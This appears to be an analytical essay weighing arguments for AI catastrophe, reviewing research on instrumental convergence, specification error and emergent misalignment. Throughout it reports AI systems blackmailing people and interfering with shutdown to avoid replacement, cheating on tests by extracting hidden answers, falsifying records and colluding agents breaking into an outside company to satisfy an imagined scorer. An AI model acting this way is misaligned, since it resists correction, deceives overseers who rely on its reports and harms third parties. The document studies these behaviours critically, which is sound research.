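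Another variation, in which Anthropic told the models that the replacement would pursue the same goal, fits the theory less well. A system that wanted to keep running only to achieve its goal would then have little reason to object, yet the rate of blackmail fell only partway and remained substantial. The researchers took this as some evidence that the models valued survival for its own sake. They also noted that a model might not have believed that its replacement would share its goal, or might not have thought about it carefully. The models may also have learned to behave this way from the many stories about threatened AIs.

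Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, used a simpler test. It gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In one set of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown 79 times. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered 7 times. In a later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade reported interference rates of up to 97% for some models and conditions.

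Maths problems offer little drama to act out, so this behaviour is harder to explain as role-play. But the instructions conflicted, because they asked the model to finish the problems and also told it about a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined whether this conflict explained the resistance. They read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out before acting and found that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared. The same wording also eliminated it in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

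This is strong evidence that those models were not determined to survive at all costs, but it doesn't rule out that convergence played a part. A model that removes an obstacle so that it can finish its task is doing what Omohundro said a chess machine would do. The reanalysis shows that, in this setting, the tendency was weak enough for one clear sentence to counteract it, which Omohundro's definition of a drive allows.

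Palisade's later paper found that several models sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to. How often they did so depended on how clearly the instruction was worded and whether the prompt encouraged the model to think about its own survival. Strangely, models were less likely to obey when the instruction appeared in the system prompt, which developers normally use for their most authoritative instructions. It is not obvious why the instruction's position would matter to a consistent planner protecting its goal. Palisade also suggested that training on maths and coding may have rewarded models for getting round obstacles, which would make the behaviour a case of reward hacking.

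### Telling convergence from role-play and confusion

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the features on which they disagree.

If a model resists shutdown because it is confused about its instructions, it should stop resisting when the priorities are made clear. Rajamanoharan and Nanda made them clear in their test. It would be hard to describe a model as confused if it kept resisting after correctly explaining, when asked, that the shutdown took priority.

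If a model is playing a part, it should resist often when the scenario resembles a thriller and rarely when it resembles routine maintenance, even if the consequences for the task are identical. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it thought it was a test. That counts against the idea that models misbehave mainly because they think nothing is at stake. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs, and what a model writes about its beliefs may not accurately explain its actions. A model can also play a character who thinks the situation is real.

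A more distinctive prediction of convergence is that resistance should increase with the harm a shutdown would do to the goal. Researchers could give a model two versions of the same dull scenario, one in which the shutdown ends the task and one in which a second system is certain to complete it just as well. They would first check that the model understood the difference. If it resisted only when the task would otherwise go unfinished, and did so across many unrelated tasks and despite clear instructions to allow the shutdown, convergence would be the best explanation. If it resisted equally in both versions, its habit of self-preservation would have come from something else. That might also be dangerous, but it would not support the claim that almost any goal leads to power-seeking.

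Researchers could also test the account that Tarsney and Carlsmith favour by varying how likely resistance seemed to succeed and how much it would harm other people, while keeping the task the same. Resistance that became more common as success seemed more likely would fit their view. If the model stopped resisting as soon as resistance would hurt someone, however likely success seemed, that would be evidence for Thorstad's view that other values can outweigh the usefulness of power. This restraint would be less reassuring if the model suspected a test, because Bostrom's pi-calculating system would also cooperate for as long as cooperation produced more digits.

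## The argument from specification error

If instrumental convergence is strong, a system with almost any goal has some reason to seek power. This does not explain how a system built by well-meaning people would come to have a harmful goal. The oldest explanation is that people would give it one by mistake, by asking for something slightly different from what they wanted.

Wiener (1960) gave the classic warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, when the best chess programs still played at an amateur level. He wrote that anyone who uses a machine that acts too fast for people to step in had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

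One of his examples was a learning machine that decides when to launch missiles. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the country's survival. Another example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

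Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* has the best-known modern example, which Thorstad quotes. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, since someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. The system reads all the medical literature and comes up with millions of untested compounds within hours, and within weeks it has given every living person several tumours because that is the fastest way to test the compounds.

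The argument behind these stories has four premises:

1. Designers can state or reward only a proxy, meaning something that roughly tracks what they want.
2. If a system optimises the proxy strongly enough, the proxy and the aim will part.
3. The gap grows as systems become more capable.
4. The result is grave, and nobody corrects it in time.

So people should make a serious effort to steer advanced AI. This argument is mechanism-specific, and it could fail in several places. For example, if people could correct the system quickly, a bad proxy would be a nuisance rather than a disaster. Wiener considered correction as important as the purpose itself. He thought that people could probably understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task.

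### When a proxy and an aim part

Suppose that in Wiener's bottle factory each bottle costs £1 to make and sells for £3, and customers buy at most 100 a day. The owner wants profit, but the machine running the factory gets one point of reward for every bottle it makes. If it makes *n* bottles in a day, the reward is *n* and the profit in pounds is 3 × min(*n*, 100) − *n*, where min(*n*, 100) is the smaller of *n* and 100.

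| Bottles made per day | Reward | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | £100 |
| 100 | 100 | £200 |
| 200 | 200 | £100 |
| 300 | 300 | £0 |
| 400 | 400 | −£100 |

As long as the factory can make at most 100 bottles a day, a higher score also means a higher profit, so no test at that scale would reveal a fault in the reward. The fault appears only when the machine becomes good enough to make more than 100, and from then on every further improvement lowers the owner's profit.

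The harm depends on surplus bottles costing money. If they cost nothing, profit would level off once the customers had enough, and the extra production would be pointless but harmless. A proxy becomes dangerous when pursuing it uses up something that the aim needs. The harm also depends on how quickly the error is corrected. At 400 bottles a day, the owner loses £700 before he notices if he counts his stock every week, and about £18,000 if he takes six months.

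The example shows that a faulty reward can seem to work well until a system becomes more capable, but not how often this happens or that the losses would be nearly as bad as those in Russell's tumour example.

### A faulty reward or a wrongly learned goal

Some supposed examples of specification error are examples of something else. Thorstad describes a system that was supposed to stack a red brick on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the top of the red brick at the moment of release, and it learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall. The system did what it was rewarded for, so the reward was at fault.

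He also describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. Here the reward was for the right thing, but the agent came to value collecting keys as well as opening chests. When keys are scarce, the two goals are hard to tell apart, because picking up every key helps the agent open more chests. In a new environment with plenty of keys, the agent kept collecting them and ignored the chests. In a similar case, an agent learned to chop trees as fast as it could in a place where they were plentiful, and it stripped the forest when researchers moved it elsewhere.

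We can usually tell the two faults apart by their scores. The brick system scored high while doing something useless, whereas the key collector scored low on its own reward because keys earned it nothing. A developer who watched only the scores would therefore catch the key collector and miss the brick system. More varied training would probably have fixed the key collector but not the brick system.

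Thorstad expects wrongly learned goals to become rarer as systems get more capable and train in a wider range of environments. A model trained on text about nearly everything is unlikely to confuse keys with chests. When he suggested the key-hoarding strategy to GPT-4o, it replied that this would be a poor way to play because the game gave points for chests. This is a good reason to expect fewer simple mistakes like this one, but it is less reassuring about goals that are hard to separate in training, such as "do the task" and "get a high score for the task", because developers mainly use the score to tell whether a model did the task.

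### Language models that understand what people mean

Today's language models learned from text, without being told, that a search for a cancer cure shouldn't begin by giving everyone cancer. They also learned many other things that no designer could have listed. This is a serious problem for the claim that designers can give a system only a crude proxy for what they want.

Garfinkel made an early version of the objection in 2018. In the classic stories, human preferences are too subtle for anyone to specify, but nobody can specify exactly how to recognise faces or fly helicopters either, and developers had already trained systems to do both. He also pointed out that in the stories someone acquires an extremely capable machine and then types in a goal such as "maximize paperclip production", whereas in machine learning developers give feedback on a system's behaviour while it is becoming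 capable.

The objection became much harder to dismiss after OpenAI released GPT-4. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, directed it at Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that had long argued that aligning AI would be extremely difficult. Barnett separates the problem of producing a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from the problem of making an AI system care about maximising those ratings.

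Barnett claims that people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good or bad and get a sensible answer, not that GPT-4 cares about human values. He considers such answers more useful than an understanding hidden inside the machine. He argues that MIRI used to present the rating problem as hard and that it is now well on the way to being solved, so he thinks MIRI's researchers should be somewhat more optimistic.

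Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion from Russell's example, which GPT-4o handled easily by refusing to give people tumours. He argues that rewards could go dramatically wrong if designers had to write them into a machine as simple instructions, such as maximising the time people spend watching videos. But we can't assume that a superintelligent system would need to receive its goals this way.

The MIRI researchers replied that they had never expected understanding to be the hard part. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments under Barnett's post that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligent system would struggle to predict what people approve of. He thinks the difficulty is in shaping what such a system prefers. Barnett quotes Soares as saying that an AI could of course read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they value, but that "the hard bit is in making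 it care". Bensinger doubted that good language skills would help much with this, and asked for concrete ways they would.

### What the older texts claimed

MIRI's older writing contains evidence for both sides. Yudkowsky's essay on the hidden complexity of wishes describes a person who wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a building, and a genie that throws her out of it. The person also wanted her alive and unhurt, and much else that he did not mention. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic". The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

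These passages support Barnett because they present omissions as a central danger. But MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, described a hypothetical cancer-curing system that kidnaps test subjects, and then made the same point that Yudkowsky and Soares made in reply, that it is not enough for a system to work out what people intended. Humans know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. The agenda also called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's intentions in full, and proposed that machines learn them from data, which is roughly what developers went on to do.

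The older texts claimed that both problems were hard. Barnett is right that one of them now looks easier, and in a reply he quotes, someone from the MIRI side admits that neither they nor Yudkowsky had expected such good language skills so early. MIRI is right that solving the rating problem would do nothing to solve the other. As Barnett says, the current arguments matter much more than who said what ten years ago.

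### Can a model's understanding replace the proxy?

One reader of Barnett's post suggested that a developer could use GPT-4's knowledge by writing a very short program that asks the model what is good. Another replied that a program could just as easily dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picked up, and that nobody thinks this would solve alignment. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system making it.

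They have a point, but even a fast and well-informed judge will sometimes be wrong if it is about as reliable as an ordinary person. A more capable system searching for whatever earns the best rating will tend to find those cases, just as the bottle factory found the region where reward and profit diverged. Bengio and colleagues' example of models that became more convincing without becoming more accurate shows that this can happen with human judges. A language model's understanding gives developers a much better proxy than "make as many bottles as possible", but it is still a proxy.

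Another of Barnett's readers asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them. This is a fair challenge to the MIRI reply. Nobody can yet read a model's motives directly from its weights, so the claim that a model understands what people want but doesn't care needs evidence from how models behave. Recent tests provide some evidence that models often cheat at tasks even when they can explain what the tasks are for.

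### How often current models cheat

The cases of faulty rewards that drew the most attention in 2025 were fairly mild, such as the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. By 2026, the most worrying evidence came from agents working alone on long programming tasks.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, has collected much of the evidence. According to a summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. This figure covers only successful runs on very hard tasks, so it does not estimate how often models cheat in ordinary use. The summary also reports 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour, about 25 of which involved deception. In five, the deception could have fooled a user who looked more closely. Anthropic documented one case in which an agent cheated to get a result,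 then reported a wider margin of error so that the result would "look plausible".

A few months later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements almost useless. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time, where the length is the time a skilled person would need. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It did not give the rate as a percentage, but it did show how much the result depends on what one does with the runs in which the model cheated:

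| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. In some runs the model exploited the testing system to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

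This is good evidence that a capable model will exploit a faulty score and that the fault can mislead evaluators, but weaker evidence that the problem grows with capability. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released months earlier. If two models of similar ability cheat at different rates, something other than ability must explain part of the difference, perhaps their training. METR adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. The comparison is rough, though, because counting every cheating run as a failure probably understates what GPT-5.6 Sol can do.

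OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was about confidential information and changed none of METR's conclusions, but also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks. Each agent had to exploit one particular weakness in a piece of software and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof. Instead, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

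Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5%.

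Many of the agents were unintentionally given impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to use could not give access to the flag. Within hours, the agents found a general way to work out the flags without breaking into anything. But a paper they had read about ExploitGym led them to believe that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got each flag. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the flags they already had would probably have been enough to pass.

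The agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool a check that did not exist. Some tried to make their records look as if they had followed the rules. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset were clearly interested in altering their own records, and about 7% falsified some entries, though all the cases METR found were small tests. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the scorer worked. Greenblatt adds that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

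### Which mechanism was at work?

The incident is a useful test of how well we can tell mechanisms apart, because several of them could produce an attack on an outside company.

The agents' aim in the Hugging Face attack was to get a passing score. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had expected to find that they were stealing the answers, which was the obvious explanation, but they already had a way to produce them. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists this among five things she got wrong. The behaviour is what we would expect from reward hacking, and it is hard to blame on unclear instructions. METR found that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. This supports the MIRI reply to Barnett, because the systems understood what people wanted and did something else.

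A simple reward hacker exploits a fault in the actual reward, as the brick-stacking system did. But these agents directed most of their effort at an imagined scorer, so the real scorer's faults can't explain what they did. It seems more likely that training had given them a general tendency to satisfy whatever they thought would judge them. If so, the incident also involved a wrongly learned goal. Earlier rewards may have taught the agents to aim to pass, and they then applied that goal in a situation their developers had not foreseen. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this remains a conjecture.

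Instrumental convergence explains some of what happened. The agents collected passwords, computing resources and access to other systems, which are useful for many purposes. Some models had appeared to protect themselves in shutdown tests, but these agents did not. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help the others. An agent whose main goal was to keep running or to get a high score itself would not have done this.

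METR found that agents often had a general inclination to help their "peers". We would not have predicted this from a faulty reward for one task or from the usefulness of power, so it needs a separate explanation. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI*, an essay published before METR's report, suggests that training on multi-agent tasks might teach models to cooperate even when nobody wants them to.

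The same essay distinguishes "score-seeking" from scheming, in which a system hides its real aims throughout development to serve a long-term plan. It finds no sign of scheming in the incident, and METR's later findings fit that reading. A better way to tell the explanations apart would be to repeat the tests in a secure setting, changing one thing at a time. If the agents stopped looking for outside access once they knew for certain that the scorer checked only the flag, that would point to score-seeking. If they kept looking even when they knew that nobody would score the run, they would have to have some other goal.

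The investigation supports only limited conclusions. It covered a short period, OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, and the researchers had so much data that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. Their evidence about motives comes largely from the reasoning that agents wrote out as they worked, which may not fully explain why the agents acted as they did.

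### Do such errors scale to catastrophe?

Thorstad accepts that some faulty rewards and wrongly learned goals will escape detection, but he sees no good reason yet to expect errors severe enough to cause a catastrophe. He says that no known example of a wrongly learned goal comes close to that severity, and that many of the examples come from very simple systems.

The second point has been weaker since July, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from simple. The first still holds. The agents broke into a company's systems and took private data, which is serious but falls far short of taking power from everyone.

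*Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* describes how pursuing a high score might lead an AI system to take control from people. People who could lower the score are a risk to it. As the system becomes more capable, the most reliable way to secure the score may eventually be to take control away from those people, even if they would have been happy to grant the score. The essay also treats the incident as evidence that a method being unfamiliar does little to stop models from using it. OpenAI presumably never rewarded its models for breaking into other companies, yet they did so without hesitation when it seemed useful. The essay sensibly cautions that the test was about hacking, so the agents may have been less willing to do something entirely different.

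The argument is weakest where it moves from seeking a high score on one task to seeking lasting control. An agent that cares only about its present task has little reason to attempt a takeover that would take longer than the task. This is less reassuring given Cotra's account, in which the agents' joint projects outlasted individual agents and one agent passed its research on to a successor with a larger budget. Short-lived agents can apparently sustain a long project together, but that doesn't show that they would do so for years or be willing to harm people on a large scale. Whether cheating teaches a model to misbehave in other ways is a separate question.

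A less dramatic route to disaster looks more plausible. AI companies increasingly rely on AI systems for research, and they hope to use them for safety research too. Score-seeking systems might produce work that only looks successful, and people in a hurry might rely on it when building something more powerful. This would only require more of what METR has already observed, agents putting great effort into making failed work look successful, and no system would have to want control. The damage would depend on what the more powerful system did, so this route still needs a further mechanism linking bad research to catastrophe.

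The outcome also depends on whether people correct the errors in time, as Wiener saw. The record so far is mixed. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, within days of the start of the attack. But OpenAI has since said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, about two months before the practice led to a serious incident.

Some corrections could make matters worse. If developers penalise only the cheating they catch, a score-seeking model can learn which kinds of cheating get caught. Participants in a discussion of the essay considered whether very thorough investigations could prevent this. They hoped that honest reporting would become the best way for a monitoring system to earn a high score. One participant thought that a few expensive investigations might be enough if models generalised well from them, but that developers would more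 probably need a method cheap enough to use widely. The reply was that a takeover attempt would itself require very powerful generalisation, so it might be enough to start by spending $10 million on each of about 20 cases and then investigate others at random.

Cotra is more alarmed than most. She compares the incident with the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit the tests it had to pass, and feels that it is "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The figure is an impression, and the rest of the way might be much harder. She forecasts more specifically that within six months agents will probably be able to run hidden copies of themselves inside an AI company. She points out that the agents in July were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and could have hidden their activities from people much better if they had tried.

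In June, METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since a company that catches obvious cheating might also catch something worse. But it warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because training might have taught it to hide its cheating rather than stop. Finding out which had happened would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which evaluators do not get in ordinary pre-release tests.

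## The argument from many possible failures

Reward hacking, a wrongly learned goal and an unexplained loyalty to other agents may all have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody has established how much each mattered. For some purposes we may not need to know. If training keeps producing many kinds of strange behaviour, some of it could be dangerous even if we can't predict which kind. Amodei makes this pooled argument in the same January 2026 essay that describes the country of geniuses.

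### Neither impossible nor inevitable

Amodei rejects two opposite views about whether powerful AI could turn on people. Some people say it can't happen because developers train models to follow instructions, just as nobody worries that a robot vacuum cleaner will murder its owner. He thinks several years of deception, blackmail and cheating by AI models have refuted this. Others say it is bound to happen. By his account, they argue that a model trains on many different tasks, that gaining power helps with most of them, and that the model therefore learns to seek power whatever it is doing. It then seeks power in the real world too, which it treats as another task.

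Amodei objects that this reasoning is a vague argument about incentives mistaken for a proof. It assumes that a model has a single narrow goal and will use whatever means serve it. He says Anthropic's research suggests that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", from their pre-training text, and that post-training mostly selects among these. Post-training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

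His own argument, which he calls "more moderate and more robust", has four premises:

1. Training produces many kinds of behaviour that developers did not want and could not foresee.
2. Some of this behaviour will be coherent, focused and persistent.
3. Some of the coherent behaviour will be destructive.
4. The more capable a system is, the more damage such behaviour can do, perhaps eventually to humanity as a whole.

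Amodei concludes that catastrophe is a real risk and that preventing it will take serious work. He does not claim that catastrophe is likely, and he denies that anyone can show from first principles that misalignment is even probable.

Amodei gives several examples of what might go wrong. A model that has read many stories about AI rebellions might come to expect that it will rebel. It might decide that humanity deserves to die because of how people treat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and wins by defeating everyone else. It might have a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person. It might enjoy power for its own sake, without having worked out that power is useful. He admits that this may sound far-fetched, but his argument doesn't depend on any particular example coming true.

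The argument works only if the fractions in the middle premises are large enough. Suppose training leaves a model with 200 unintended habits, a tenth of them are persistent, and one in 20 of the persistent ones is dangerous. We should then expect one dangerous habit per model (200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1). If only one in 1,000 of the persistent habits is dangerous, we should expect one dangerous habit per 50 models. Amodei gives no figures, so the strength of the argument depends on the evidence for each premise.

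### One bad habit can bring others

The evidence is best for the premise about unforeseen behaviour. Goblins are one example. More strangely, researchers have found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this effect "emergent misalignment".

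The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. The code was the same, so Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalizes the bad intent the answers seem to imply. A model that secretly gives people dangerous code behaves like a malicious character, and training may strengthen that whole character.

Cheating can have a similar effect in more realistic training. Amodei describes an experiment, published by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2025, that used Anthropic's real training environments. The instructions told Claude not to cheat, but some environments made cheating possible, and it cheated. It then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei thinks Claude had "decided it must be a 'bad person'". He reports that Anthropic solved the problem by inviting Claude to cheat instead, explaining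 that this would help the company understand its training environments.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer an explanation, based on simpler cases, for why permission to cheat can make a model better behaved. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without that instruction, but still often used capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general habits. Telling a model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant likewise greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three sets of examples. These tests used ordinary fine-tuning on fixed examples, which is simpler than the reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiment.

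Other researchers doubt that the spreading effect is as robust as it first appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect by training one model on risky financial advice. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure the model, and further risky advice did not bring the misbehaviour back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again. Much of the apparent cure had therefore depended on a superficial difference in length.

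Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, training eight openly available models on each of 13 sets of examples. They scored the change in each model's behaviour from 0, meaning no change, to 1, the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The averages had no clear link with model size, and the two newest models scored lowest. That is encouraging, but Qwen3.8-27B may have barely changed because the training method reached only part of its unusual design.

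These doubts do little to weaken Amodei's first premise, because side effects are harder to predict if the length of an answer can determine whether a model recovers. They matter more for the claim that training gives models a lasting bad character, since a character that came and went with small changes to the data would not be very persistent.

### Random errors or consistent aims

Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour they found as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". A model that suggests enslaving humanity in one conversation and gives bad medical advice in the next isn't pursuing a goal. Their result is the best evidence that training has unforeseen effects, but it provides little support for the premise that some of those effects will be coherent and persistent.

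Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether models fail consistently or at random. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts. Bias is the difference between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. In the simplest version,

error = bias² + variance.

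Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose that the right answer to a question is 10:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 0 | 16 | 100% |
| 9 or 11, equally often | 0 | 1 | 100% |

A model that always answers 14 seems to have the wrong goal, while one that alternates between 6 and 14 seems to have no stable goal. Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which newer models have since surpassed.

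Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The results for model size were mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as random as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their published summary gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry.

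The forum user RobertM objects, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that this is not what people usually mean by incoherence. For example, the model in the last row of the table, which answers 9 or 11, is always nearly right, but it counts as completely incoherent because its small errors are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. By the same measure, a broken machine that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent. RobertM also points out that in another family of models, Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions.

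The research team accepted some of this in a reply. They said they had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems, and had studied only one kind of coherence, whether a model makes the same errors each time it tries a task. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

The finding about longer reasoning has a different problem. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions may explain the result. Models reason for longer about harder questions, and Hägele and colleagues allowed for this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. But a long chain of reasoning can probably make more answers look plausible than a short one. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers even if the model became no less coherent.

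It is also risky to infer a system's aims from how much its results vary. A burglar who tries a different house every night gets varied results but has the same aim throughout. The study used tasks with clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues did not think training had rewarded the models for the wrong thing on those tasks. They worry that if a training objective is faulty, errors caused by that fault would come to dominate as models improve. Their results may therefore reduce concern about randomly acquired goals but leave most of the concern about badly chosen rewards.

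Amodei expects systems to become more coherent as they improve, because longer tasks require it. This is compatible with the study, since a model may succeed at longer and longer tasks and still be unpredictable when it fails. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence for his premise than anything in the study, because hundreds of agents kept working for days towards an aim that nobody had given them. We can't tell from one incident how common such behaviour is, but his premise is only that some unwanted behaviour will be like this.

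### From strange to destructive

Amodei relies mainly on laboratory tests to support the claim that some coherent behaviour will be destructive. In one, Anthropic gave Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil, and Claude deceived employees and undermined their instructions. In others, models blackmailed people who were about to shut them down. Critics say that such tests entrap the model by putting it in a situation that practically calls for bad behaviour. Amodei replies that real training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment revealed one in Anthropic's own environments. His reply is a fair argument that such traps exist, but it doesn't establish how many there are or how bad their effects would be.

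Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, find the record of misbehaviour much less alarming. Their paper predates Amodei's essay and responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by present methods would have alien preferences and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Their evidence includes blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, flattery, and a period when the chatbot Grok was wildly antisemitic. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so the examples suggest human drives rather than alien ones. They add that the behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use AI every day but hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill people.

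The comparison with people is a good answer to a theory about alien minds, but a weaker one to Amodei, who already thinks that models get their motives from human writing. He points out that a small fraction of humans cause severe harm despite an ordinary upbringing that taught them "don't hurt people", and he worries about a much more powerful version of such a person. While a violent person is one among billions, a violent tendency in a model may be present in every copy of it.

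A better objection is that persistent destructive behaviour is rare. If it were common, we would probably have seen more of it by now, given how many people use these systems. But most chatbot conversations offer little opportunity for serious harm, so a low rate in them may not be good evidence about agents that control computers for weeks. We would learn more from the rate among agents with wide access and little supervision, but these are still fairly new.

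### Repair by trial and error

Barnett and colleagues also argue that even if there are many possible faults, people can fix them as they appear. Manufacturers made cars and planes much safer by selling them, seeing what went wrong and improving the next version. They say the same process made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without anyone discovering a grand solution to alignment.

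Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can test and correct an AI system only until it is strong enough to kill everyone, and that after this point the developers' methods have to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues doubt the dividing line will be so sharp. Microsoft, for example, can't easily be switched off, but it can't take over the world either. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and expect people to be able to learn from what happens during it.

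This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a sudden jump in capability. It also counts against Amodei, who says the traps he worries about are especially likely to appear when AI systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful. If that transition takes years, many of the traps should appear in a mild form first.

But people can repair only the faults they can find, and some recent repairs seem to have hidden the fault instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples in with the bad ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and changing the instructions during training. All three can make a model look well behaved on the usual questions, but the misbehaviour came back when the questions resembled the bad training examples.

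In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when users said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when users said they were bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful answers. Less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers in a format borrowed from computer code.

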